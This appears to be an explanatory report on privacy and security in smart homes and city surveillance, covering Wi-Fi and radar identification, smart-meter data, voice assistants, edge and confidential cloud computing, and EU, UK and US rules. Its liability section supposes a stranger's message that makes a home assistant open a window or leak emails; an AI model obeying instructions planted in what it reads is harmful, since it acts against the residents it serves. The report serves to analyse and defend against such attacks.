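Both can identify people under controlled conditions. In *Beyond Gait*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) used radar to record 11 volunteers as they walked, sat down, lay down and got up. Their model identified the right person 70.2% of the time, compared with 9% for a random guess. Accuracy was 68.0% when the model also had to infer the activity.

The volunteers followed a fixed routine in one conference room, and the model had been trained on all 11. A household usually has fewer people to tell apart, which makes the task easier, but they move less predictably. This radar's processing also filters out anything that stays still, which hides a sleeping resident but could also hide someone lying motionless after a fall.

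The evidence for Wi-Fi is stronger. Since Wi-Fi 5, routers have been able to aim their signals at particular devices, a technique called beamforming. Phones and laptops help by regularly sending unencrypted reports of how the signal reaches them. A person who walks past changes these reports. In *BFId*, Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025) recorded 197 people and identified them from the reports with 99.5% accuracy. An eavesdropper would need only ordinary Wi-Fi hardware within range, and no access to the household's network.

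Todt and colleagues checked that their model was recognising people rather than recording sessions. When they gave it recordings of the empty room, it matched them to the previous or next participant only 2.3% of the time. Identification also worked when the reporting device was in the neighbouring room.

The attack could only match a person to someone in the model's training data, and the researchers controlled what participants wore. When they trained the model on reports from one device and tested it on reports from a device elsewhere, accuracy was usually below 5%. A stranger therefore could not learn a resident's name just by switching on a laptop, but someone who had already collected labelled recordings from the same position might recognise a resident later.

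A household that refuses a Wi-Fi fall detector still faces this risk, because ordinary routers and phones already exchange the reports. Todt and colleagues found that sending the reports less often barely reduced accuracy. Encrypting them would require changing the Wi-Fi standard, and adding noise could weaken the connection. *Protecting Human Activity Signatures in Compressed IEEE 802.11 CSI Feedback* (2025) proposes a type of report that has a mathematical privacy guarantee and is meant to preserve network performance.

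### How often does an electricity meter need to report?

A smart meter measures a home's total electricity use, but *Real-Time Privacy-Preserving Data Release for Smart Meters* (2019) explains that simple algorithms can infer from that total which types of appliance are running. How much they can infer depends on the interval between readings.

Suppose a kettle uses 3,000 watts for three minutes, and a car charger uses 7,000 watts for six hours. The table shows how much each adds to a reading of average power.

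| Interval | Readings a day | Kettle adds | Car charger adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1,440 | 3,000 W | 7,000 W |
| 15 minutes | 96 | 600 W | 7,000 W |
| 1 hour | 24 | 150 W | 7,000 W |
| 1 day | 1 | 6 W | 1,750 W |

When a smart meter records electricity use every minute, the kettle shows when someone got up. In hourly readings, the kettle adds about as much as a few light bulbs, while a charging electric car is still obvious. According to *Review of Smart Meter Data Analytics* (2018), software becomes far worse at detecting an appliance once the time between readings exceeds about half the time the appliance runs. That would be 90 seconds for the kettle and three hours for the car. Even daily totals can show that a family is on holiday.

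Long-running appliances also offer most of the savings. If electricity costs 30 cents per kilowatt-hour in the evening and 20 cents at night, charging the car at night saves €4.20 on 42 kilowatt-hours. Delaying the kettle until night would save only 1.5 cents, and few people would want to wait that long. A household can therefore hide many short activities and still keep most of the savings.

El Makroum and colleagues built a home energy agent that downloads the next day's prices, one for each of 96 15-minute periods, and looks for the cheapest time to run each appliance. A two-hour wash has 89 possible start times. The calculation needs prices and running times, but no record of when anyone used the kettle. However, the researchers ran the agent's language models through an outside company's service, so details of the household's plans could still leave the home.

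The electricity supplier has a stronger reason to want frequent readings. If the price changes every 15 minutes, the bill depends on how much electricity the home used in each period. The meter could calculate the bill itself and send only the amount owed, but the supplier would then have less information for checking mistakes or forecasting demand.

Grid operators can need even more frequent readings. In direct load control, an operator briefly adjusts many heaters or air conditioners to balance supply and demand. *Quantifying the Utility-Privacy Tradeoff in Direct Load Control Programs* (Dong, Cárdenas and colleagues, 2014) simulates this and finds that control worsens as readings become less frequent. It also derives an upper limit on what an observer could infer from the readings, whatever algorithm the observer uses. An operator could use both results to choose the longest interval between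 readings that still gives adequate control.

Besides reporting at longer intervals, a meter can add noise to its readings, or a neighbourhood can combine its readings before anyone sees them. *Real-Time Privacy-Preserving Data Release for Smart Meters* warns that less frequent readings can delay the detection of critical events and that combined readings are less precise. But it finds that under some conditions, protecting privacy sacrifices much less than expected.

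### What can users refuse to send a voice assistant?

Users of current home assistants can usually stop their recordings from being saved, but they can't stop their requests from being processed in the cloud. Some Echo owners had a stronger option, a local-processing setting, until Amazon withdrew it in March 2025 (The Star, *Amazon ends little-used privacy feature that let Echo users opt out*, 2025).

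Few people lost the local processing setting. According to SecurityWeek, it worked on only three Echo models, for US customers who used English, and Amazon said that less than 0.03% of customers had turned it on. That figure is weak evidence that people did not want local processing, since most customers could not choose it. Amazon moved those who had used the setting to one called "Don't save recordings", under which Amazon still receives the audio but does not keep it.

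WashU's *How Alexa is listening* reports that Voice ID, which recognises individual speakers, does not work for customers who refuse to have recordings saved. Without Voice ID, an Echo in a shared flat has less information to tell the tenant from a visiting friend. A household that protects its recordings from Amazon may then find it harder to protect one resident's information from another. Amazon could avoid this conflict by storing the voice profile on the speaker.

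Google offers a similar choice. Users of Gemini for Home can opt out of having their audio saved and turn off their history, but their requests still go to Google's servers.

Accidental activations are a separate problem, because the user has not chosen to send anything. A stricter wake-word detector would send fewer stray remarks but ignore more genuine requests. A second, larger detector on the speaker could do the job of Amazon's second check, which runs in the cloud, but the speaker would need a faster chip.

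Local speech recognition might not keep a request private either. If a smart speaker turns speech into text and sends the text to a cloud model, the company still receives the user's words, though not their voice or the sounds in the room.

### Processing the data at home

Edge processing gives a household the simplest form of protection, because a company cannot lose or misuse data it never receives. A fall detector could work like this:

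1. The sensor stores the last few seconds of readings in the device's memory.
2. A program on the device checks them for a fall.
3. If it finds one, the device sends an alert with the time and the room.
4. New readings overwrite the old ones.

Owners can test part of this themselves by disconnecting the internet to see whether the detector still recognises a fall, or by measuring how much data it sends. Encryption hides what the data contain but not how much is sent, and a device advertised as sending only alerts should not upload gigabytes a day. Even if the device passes, a later software update could change its behaviour, and an intruder who breaks into it can still reach the live sensor.

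Privacy mainly requires computing power. The sensor unit in *TaFall* costs about $18, but the detector ran on a laptop with a powerful graphics card. A multimodal model that can interpret many kinds of scene needs far more computing power. The vision model that Zhang and colleagues tested in *PromptShield-Home* has 30 billion parameters and needs about 60 GB of graphics memory, at two bytes per parameter.

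Smaller and compressed models have expanded what home devices can run. Storing each parameter in half a byte would shrink a 30-billion-parameter model to about 15 GB, usually with some loss of accuracy, though running it would take additional working memory. Google's Gemma 3n, released in 2025, accepts text, images and sound and can run in 2 to 3 GB of memory, little enough for a phone.

It is less clear that models of this size are reliable enough. Junca and Junca cite a test in which open models with 8 billion parameters recognised falls in ordinary video with an F1 score of about 0.68, and mostly described a fallen person as "lying". In El Makroum and colleagues' tests, a 70-billion-parameter model scheduled three appliances together in every scenario. A 32-billion-parameter model scheduled single appliances perfectly but struggled with all three. Those models date from 2024 and 2025,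 and newer small models may do better.

A household does not always need a large model. A conventional optimisation program found schedules as cheap as the 70-billion-parameter model's, and it could run on a modest home computer. A small local model would then only need to turn the user's request into settings for that program.

### Learning from homes without collecting their recordings

A detector trained in a laboratory may perform badly in a real bedroom, so manufacturers have a good reason to want data from homes. Federated learning lets them improve a shared model without collecting the recordings:

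1. The company sends the current model to many homes.
2. Each device trains its copy on local data.
3. The device sends back the changes to the model's weights, but not the data.
4. The company averages the changes and sends out an improved model.

Homes with more examples usually count for more in the average:

New weight = old weight + sum of (home's examples ÷ all examples) × home's change

If one home has 100 examples and would raise a weight by 0.04, and another has 300 examples and would leave it unchanged, the shared weight rises by 0.01.

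The changes can still reveal the data a device learned from. Zhu, Liu and Han showed in 2019 that an observer could reconstruct training images from unprotected updates. *Secure aggregation* hides each update by having devices add random numbers that cancel out in the total. For example, one home adds 7 to its update and another subtracts 7, so the company learns the correct sum but neither original value. Differential privacy can also protect the combined model by adding noise to limit how much one person's data can affect it, but the noise makes the model less accurate.

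Outsiders can inspect the software on a device they own and check what it sends, but they generally cannot confirm what the company's server does with the updates or whether the other participants are real homes. A dishonest server could group one real home with fake participants whose updates it already knows, then subtract those updates from the total to recover the real home's update.

Federated learning also does not solve the shortage of recorded falls. Most homes will never record one, and a device cannot label a fall correctly unless someone tells it what happened. Homes could supply many more examples of harmless events, such as a resident doing yoga, which would help a detector raise fewer false alarms. Federated learning does not change where a voice assistant handles requests, so an assistant could use it to improve wake-word detection and still send every command to the cloud.

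### Sealed computers in the cloud

A trusted execution environment lets a household use a large cloud model while limiting what the cloud's operator can see. The device first checks which software the server is running, a step called remote attestation:

1. When the server starts, its hardware computes a short code, or fingerprint, from the software it loads.
2. The hardware signs the fingerprint with a secret key.
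3. The user's device checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of approved software.
4. If they match, the device encrypts the request so that only the protected environment can read it.
5. The model processes the request there and returns an encrypted answer.

Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether that program is safe. If the approved software contains a flaw or keeps a log, the fingerprint will still match. Outsiders therefore need to examine the software.

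**Apple's Private Cloud Compute**, announced in June 2024, handles requests that are too demanding for a model on an iPhone, iPad or Mac. It runs on servers with Apple's own chips. Apple designed the servers to delete the user's data after answering and to give Apple staff no general way to log in. A relay run by another company hides the user's IP address.

Apple records a fingerprint of each production version of its server software in a public log that it cannot change without detection, and a user's device sends data only to servers whose software is in the log. Apple also committed to publishing the software itself. In October 2024 it released tools that let researchers run the software on a Mac, along with source code for some components, and offered up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws.

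So researchers can look for a hidden logging function and check that the version they examined is one that devices accept. They cannot examine the chips in Apple's data centres in the same way, so users still have to trust that Apple built the hardware as described and has protected the keys used to authenticate it.

**Google's Private AI Compute**, announced in November 2025, applies the same idea to Gemini models on Google's specialised AI chips. At launch, outsiders had to rely mainly on Google's technical description and a review by the security company NCC Group. Such a review is useful, but it describes the system at one point in time, and other researchers cannot repeat it without similar access.

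NCC Group found that the timing of traffic through the relay that hides users' IP addresses could, under certain conditions, help identify a user. Google considered the risk low because many people use the system at once. NCC Group also found three flaws in the attestation process that an attacker might use to disrupt the service, and Google said it was working on fixes. NCC Group concluded that the design strongly limited access to users' data unless Google as an organisation decided to change it, so the system protects users better against a rogue employee than against the company.

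Physical attacks are a more general weakness. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to intercept data between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from protected environments on Intel and AMD processors, which an attacker could use to make an unprotected computer pass attestation. The attack requires physical access to a server, so a remote hacker could not use it, but an insider at a data centre might. Google's system uses AMD's technology for part of its work, but the researchers did not demonstrate the attack on Google's or Apple's service.

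Apple launched its system for phones, tablets and computers, and Google began with features on Pixel phones. Neither system covered smart speakers at launch. In its statement about ending local processing on the Echo, Amazon referred to "Amazon's secure cloud" but offered customers no comparable way to check what software would receive their voices.

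## What do laws and official standards require?

EU and UK law sets security rules for makers of connected devices, and data protection law limits what organisations may do with recordings of people. The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI in critical infrastructure and for biometric identification, but most of these start only in December 2027. The United States has no general federal law on the security of household devices, and its planned security label is voluntary.

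An AI agent falls under whichever rules cover the product it runs in, the data it handles or the job it does. None of these laws imposes separate duties for AI agents.

| Rule | Who must follow it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers and sellers of connected products | Reporting duties apply; most others start on 11 December 2027 |
| EU radio equipment rules | Makers of internet-connected wireless devices | Security requirements apply since August 2025 |
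| UK product security law | Makers and sellers of consumer devices | Applies since 29 April 2024 |
| ETSI EN 303 645 | Nobody directly | Voluntary standard |
| US Cyber Trust Mark | Makers that choose to apply | No labelled products yet |
| GDPR | Organisations, and some private individuals | Applies since May 2018 |
| EU AI Act | Providers and users of AI systems | Bans apply; most high-risk duties start in 2027 or 2028 |

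### Security rules for connected devices

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that connect directly or indirectly to another device or network, as McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act* explains. It also covers cloud services that the maker designs and the product needs in order to work. From December 2027, makers may sell only products that have no known exploitable flaws, have secure default settings and are protected against unauthorised access. Products may process only the data they need for their purpose.

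The Act classes smart-home voice assistants, door locks, security cameras and baby monitors as "important" products. Manufacturers can assess the compliance of these products themselves only if they fully apply recognised standards. Otherwise, they need an outside assessor. A company that breaks the main requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

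The reporting duties started earlier, on 11 September 2026. Until then, companies had shared information about flaws mainly by choice, according to Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *Get Ready*. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) sets out the deadlines. Suppose a camera maker learns at nine on Monday morning that attackers are using a flaw in its product:

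1. It must send an early warning by nine on Tuesday.
2. It must send a full notification by nine on Thursday.
3. It must file a final report within 14 days of having a fix or another way to reduce the risk.

A severe security incident has the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due within a month. Makers file through the *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, which is run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. In exceptional cases, a national response team can delay passing a report to its counterparts, according to the European Commission.

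The third deadline starts only when a fix or workaround exists, so the reporting duty sets no deadline for repairs. The duty also applies only when there is evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw. DJI therefore probably would not have had to report its robot vacuum flaw, which an owner found and disclosed. From December 2027, however, the access-control requirement would cover such a flaw.

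The EU Cyber Resilience Act also lets makers set a support period based on a product's expected use, normally at least five years, but a door lock can stay in service much longer. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) describes the duty more broadly, with makers responsible for handling flaws throughout a product's operational life.

**The UK** has fewer requirements, but they already apply. Under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 and its 2023 regulations, makers of consumer devices must:

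- avoid universal default passwords
- publish a way to report security problems
- state the minimum period for which they will supply security updates.

The law does not set a minimum length for that period. A maker can comply by announcing a short one, although buyers can then compare it with a rival's. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

These three requirements come from the start of EN 303 645, a standard from the European standards body ETSI. The full standard has 13 groups of security provisions, including secure communication, software integrity and easy deletion of personal data. One group calls for input validation, which helps against malformed data that crashes a program but would do little against a malicious calendar title, because the title is valid text. ETSI's 2025 specification for AI systems, TS 104 223, addresses indirect prompt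 injection, but it is also voluntary.

**The US Cyber Trust Mark** is a label with a QR code that links to security information about a product. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) created the scheme in *Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things* (2024). The first lead administrator withdrew in December 2025 during an FCC inquiry into its alleged ties to China. The FCC replaced it with the ioXt Alliance, an industry group, in *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026).

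The FCC aims to get Cyber Trust Mark labels onto products in 2027. The law firm Wiley's *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* notes that the security controls and the tests for them remain unsettled. Geller (2026) reports in *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program* that the FCC is also seeking comments on the label's design and on checks after products go on sale. The comment period ends on 23 December.

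The scheme's scope fits home agents poorly. It covers the app and server a device needs, but not outside components the maker does not control. A labelled thermostat could therefore be controlled by a third-party agent that nobody assessed. The scheme also excludes products intended mainly for businesses or industry, which would rule out most city camera networks.

One US restriction is binding, but it depends on where a product is made. *The US government just blacklisted foreign-made robots and power inverters* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the FCC added foreign-made humanoid robots, four-legged robots and power inverters to its Covered List. New models on the list cannot get the FCC approval they need for sale. The rule applies regardless of whether a particular robot is secure, so an American robot with a badly protected camera could still pass.

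### Personal data and a camera that films the street

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it require data minimisation, meaning that personal data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for a stated purpose. For example, an assistant that warms the living room for a dinner needs the time of the dinner, but probably not the guest list. The controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process the data, has to justify choices such as how many days to keep data and what camera resolution to use, because the GDPR does not specify them.

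The regulation exempts individuals engaged in "purely personal or household" activity, so the tenant in the shared flat does not need a legal basis to let the speaker hear the visiting friend. The company behind the speaker is not exempt, so the friend can still ask the company for access to any personal data it holds about them. The exemption may also protect a resident who uses the assistant to monitor a partner. The partner would then have to rely on other laws, such as those against stalking.

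In the *Ryneš* case of 2014, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption for home cameras does not cover a camera that records even part of a public space. František Ryneš had installed a camera after attacks on his family's home in the Czech Republic. It filmed the entrance, the public footpath and the house opposite, and the footage helped police identify two suspects. Such cameras can still be lawful, since protecting a home can be a legitimate reason to film. The court applied the directive that preceded the GDPR, but the GDPR has the same exemption.

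An owner whose doorbell films the pavement therefore becomes a controller, and has to tell people about the camera, limit what it records and answer requests for copies. In 2021 a county court in Oxford, England, applied these principles to a neighbour's Ring devices and found that their long-range audio recording was excessive for protecting a home. The owner could have reduced the problem by turning off audio recording or pointing the camera away from the street.

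Neither case concerned an agent. If an agent searches a doorbell's archive for every visit by one neighbour, the purpose changes from protecting the door to tracking a person, even though the camera records the same things as before. Data minimisation covers this in principle, but a householder may not realise that a casual question to an assistant can have legal consequences.

### Which AI Act duties moved?

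The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI and imposes detailed duties on others that it classes as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of the Act's dates when it took effect on 27 July 2026. The general application date remained 2 August 2026, as a timeline by the privacy research organisation FPF (2026) shows.

| Duties | Original date | Current date |
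|---|---|---|
| Ban on most live biometric identification by police in public | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, including critical infrastructure and biometrics | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under EU safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

**Critical infrastructure.** The EU AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers will have to manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight and protect the system against attack. Operators will have to assign trained people to supervise it. Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure* confirms that these duties will not apply until December 2027. Existing cybersecurity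 law applies to utilities in the meantime, but detailed guidance on AI in control systems, such as that from CISA and its partners, is voluntary.

The Omnibus also narrowed what counts as a safety component. A provider's stated purpose now matters more, and a system meant only for automation, convenience or better performance has no "safety function". A company could present a traffic-light agent as a way to shorten queues, but the definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people or property. A city that keeps a separate controller to prevent conflicting green lights could argue more strongly that the agent is not a safety component. The Commission has issued draft guidelines on classification, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, but they are not final law.

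**Biometric identification** means recognising people by comparing features such as their face or gait with stored data. Police may do this live in public only for narrow purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim, preventing an imminent threat to life or locating a suspect in certain serious crimes. National law must allow the use, and a court or independent authority must normally approve it first.

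The Act classes searching recorded footage for a face as high-risk but does not ban it. When police use such a search to find a suspect, the Act will generally require approval from a court or another authority within 48 hours. This requirement has been postponed, as have the duties for the National Law Review's other examples of high-risk AI in law enforcement. In the meantime, data protection law and national police law still apply.

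### A message opens a window

Suppose a stranger's message makes the tenant's home assistant open a window in an EU country, and rain ruins the floor. Several parties could be responsible:

| Party | Rules that may apply | Unsettled point |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Computer crime law | Does misleading a model count as breaching a security measure? |
| Maker of the assistant | Cyber Resilience Act and product liability law | Is a model's tendency to follow the message a product flaw? |
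| Maker of an outside agent | Product liability law, and possibly the Cyber Resilience Act | Who is at fault when one company supplies the agent and another supplies the controls? |
| Maker of the window motor | Cyber Resilience Act and product liability law | Should the motor have rejected a command with valid credentials? |
| Tenant | Usually contract or negligence law | Was connecting the inbox to the window careless? |

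The attack would probably trigger the reporting duty, because the Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability broadly enough to include a weakness that lets a message control the window. A maker might argue that the model merely made a mistake. The Act does not specifically address that argument, and no court appears to have ruled on it.

The assistant is unlikely to be high-risk under the AI Act. Its use is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and opening a window at the wrong time is not enough to make it high-risk through product safety law. The maker would still have to tell users that they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious, but telling them would not prevent the window from opening at the wrong time.

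A new EU product liability directive may help the tenant more. It treats software as a product and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. The tenant would have to show that the assistant was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was negligent. A malicious stranger's involvement does not by itself reduce the maker's liability. A ruined floor clearly counts as property damage, but it is less clear whether the directive would cover belongings a burglar stole through the window.

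If the message also made the assistant leak emails, the GDPR would apply to the company too. The company would normally have 72 hours to report the data breach to the regulator. If the message affected only the window, there may be no personal data breach.

In the UK, an assistant could meet all three product requirements and still follow the instructions in the message, because none of the requirements covers how software handles the text it reads. In the US, the tenant would mostly depend on contract terms, state liability law and consumer protection authorities.

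### A city buys a searchable camera network

If an EU city buys cameras with software that lets officers search footage in ordinary words, the city or its police force is the controller because it decides what the footage is used for. The supplier is usually a processor, which may use the data only on the controller's instructions. EU law also requires a privacy impact assessment before large-scale monitoring of public places begins.

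Under the AI Act, the rules depend on the kind of search:

| Search | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| A number plate or "a red van with a ladder" | Data protection law, but not the biometric rules |
| "A person in a yellow raincoat" | Probably the same, if the software does not identify the person from their body |
| A face in recorded footage | High-risk, with duties from December 2027 |
| Live face matching by police | Banned with narrow exceptions |

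An agent complicates these distinctions because it could find out where a person lives without any biometric search. It could start with the yellow raincoat, find the person getting into a van, read the plate and search for the van on other days. The GDPR or its counterpart for police would still require the search to be necessary and to have a lawful purpose, but the AI Act's biometric safeguards might never apply.

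The city remains responsible for what it does with the results. The supplier is responsible for the security of its product and for any use it makes of the footage for its own purposes.

Limits on license plate readers in American cities vary by state. New Hampshire requires police to delete plate records within three minutes unless they produce a match or fall under another exception. A Virginia law that took effect in July 2025 let police keep records for up to 21 days and restricted the purposes for which they may use the readers. California requires operators to publish a usage policy and log searches, and it restricts data sharing by public agencies.

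The difference in retention matters more with an agent. An agent couldn't reconstruct someone's week from three minutes of records, but 21 days of records would include three weekly visits to a clinic. These laws concern number-plate readers, so they may not cover a camera that tracks pedestrians, such as Flock's Condor.

States have begun to enforce their rules on sharing licence-plate data. In August 2025 Illinois officials said an audit had found that Flock gave US border agents access to Illinois plate data in breach of state law. Flock paused its federal pilot programmes. In October 2025 California's attorney general sued the city of El Cajon for sharing plate data with agencies in other states. Cities can also let their plate-reader programmes end, as Austin, Texas, did in mid-2025 after residents objected.

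### What have regulators punished?

The best-documented cases against home device companies concern recordings. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Amazon's Ring of letting employees and contractors view customers' private videos and failing to stop hackers from taking over cameras. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million. Amazon agreed to pay another $25 million over claims that it kept children's Alexa voice recordings for too long and undermined parents' requests to delete them. These cases show that regulators can use existing consumer law against careless data handling, even if that law doesn't mention AI.

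European regulators have also acted against tracking in public places. Spain's data protection authority fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million in 2021 for using facial recognition on shoppers. Courts sometimes disagree with regulators, as in Enschede's Wi-Fi counting case.

The FCC's recent penalties are narrower. Law360's *FCC Floats $200K In Fines Over 'Covered List' Probes* reports proposed fines, averaging about $25,000, against eight companies for allegedly ignoring questions about restricted devices, not for selling insecure products.

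No public penalty for a hijacked home agent appears to exist. With no confirmed attacks on strangers' homes, regulators have had little to investigate.

### Are binding rules worth the cost?

Buyers cannot inspect a company's server before they choose a camera, and they cannot repair the server afterwards. Companies that spend money on security may therefore gain little over cheaper rivals. Voluntary measures have left gaps. Some manufacturers in Consumer Reports' survey had no formal programme for handling reports of flaws, and no product carried the Cyber Trust Mark more than three years after the label was announced in July 2023.

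The European Commission's impact assessment for the Cyber Resilience Act estimated that compliance would cost up to €29 billion and that fewer security incidents could save companies €180 billion to €290 billion a year. Both figures are forecasts by the institution that proposed the law, so they are weaker evidence than measured results. But the savings could fall well short of the estimate and still exceed the costs.

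Industry's objections are strongest where companies have to comply before anyone has explained how. The Omnibus acknowledges that late technical standards and slow national authorities made the AI Act's burden "heavier than expected". Companies can also face two sets of rules for the same machine. The EU has responded by moving AI in machinery mainly under machinery law and by confirming that meeting the Cyber Resilience Act can satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement where the two overlap. Both changes reduce duplicate work while keeping a security requirement.

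American companies have raised similar concerns. *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026) reports that an advisory committee wanted five years between renewals to reduce the burden on manufacturers. The FCC bureau prefers three because threats change quickly, and it is also considering more frequent checks on baby monitors and home cameras. Wiley says companies that use the label could face lawsuits over their security claims because the FCC declined to give them legal protection. Law360's *FCC Nat'l Security Clampdown Draws Rare Industry Rebukes* reports that business groups have also objected to the FCC's import restrictions.

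Postponing the AI Act's duties also has a drawback that will last beyond December 2027. If a maker has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before that date, it can keep selling further units of that system without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. The Act as passed in 2024 set a final deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. A supplier could replace an agent's underlying language model overnight while keeping the same cameras and screens, and the Omnibus does not specify whether that counts as a significant change.
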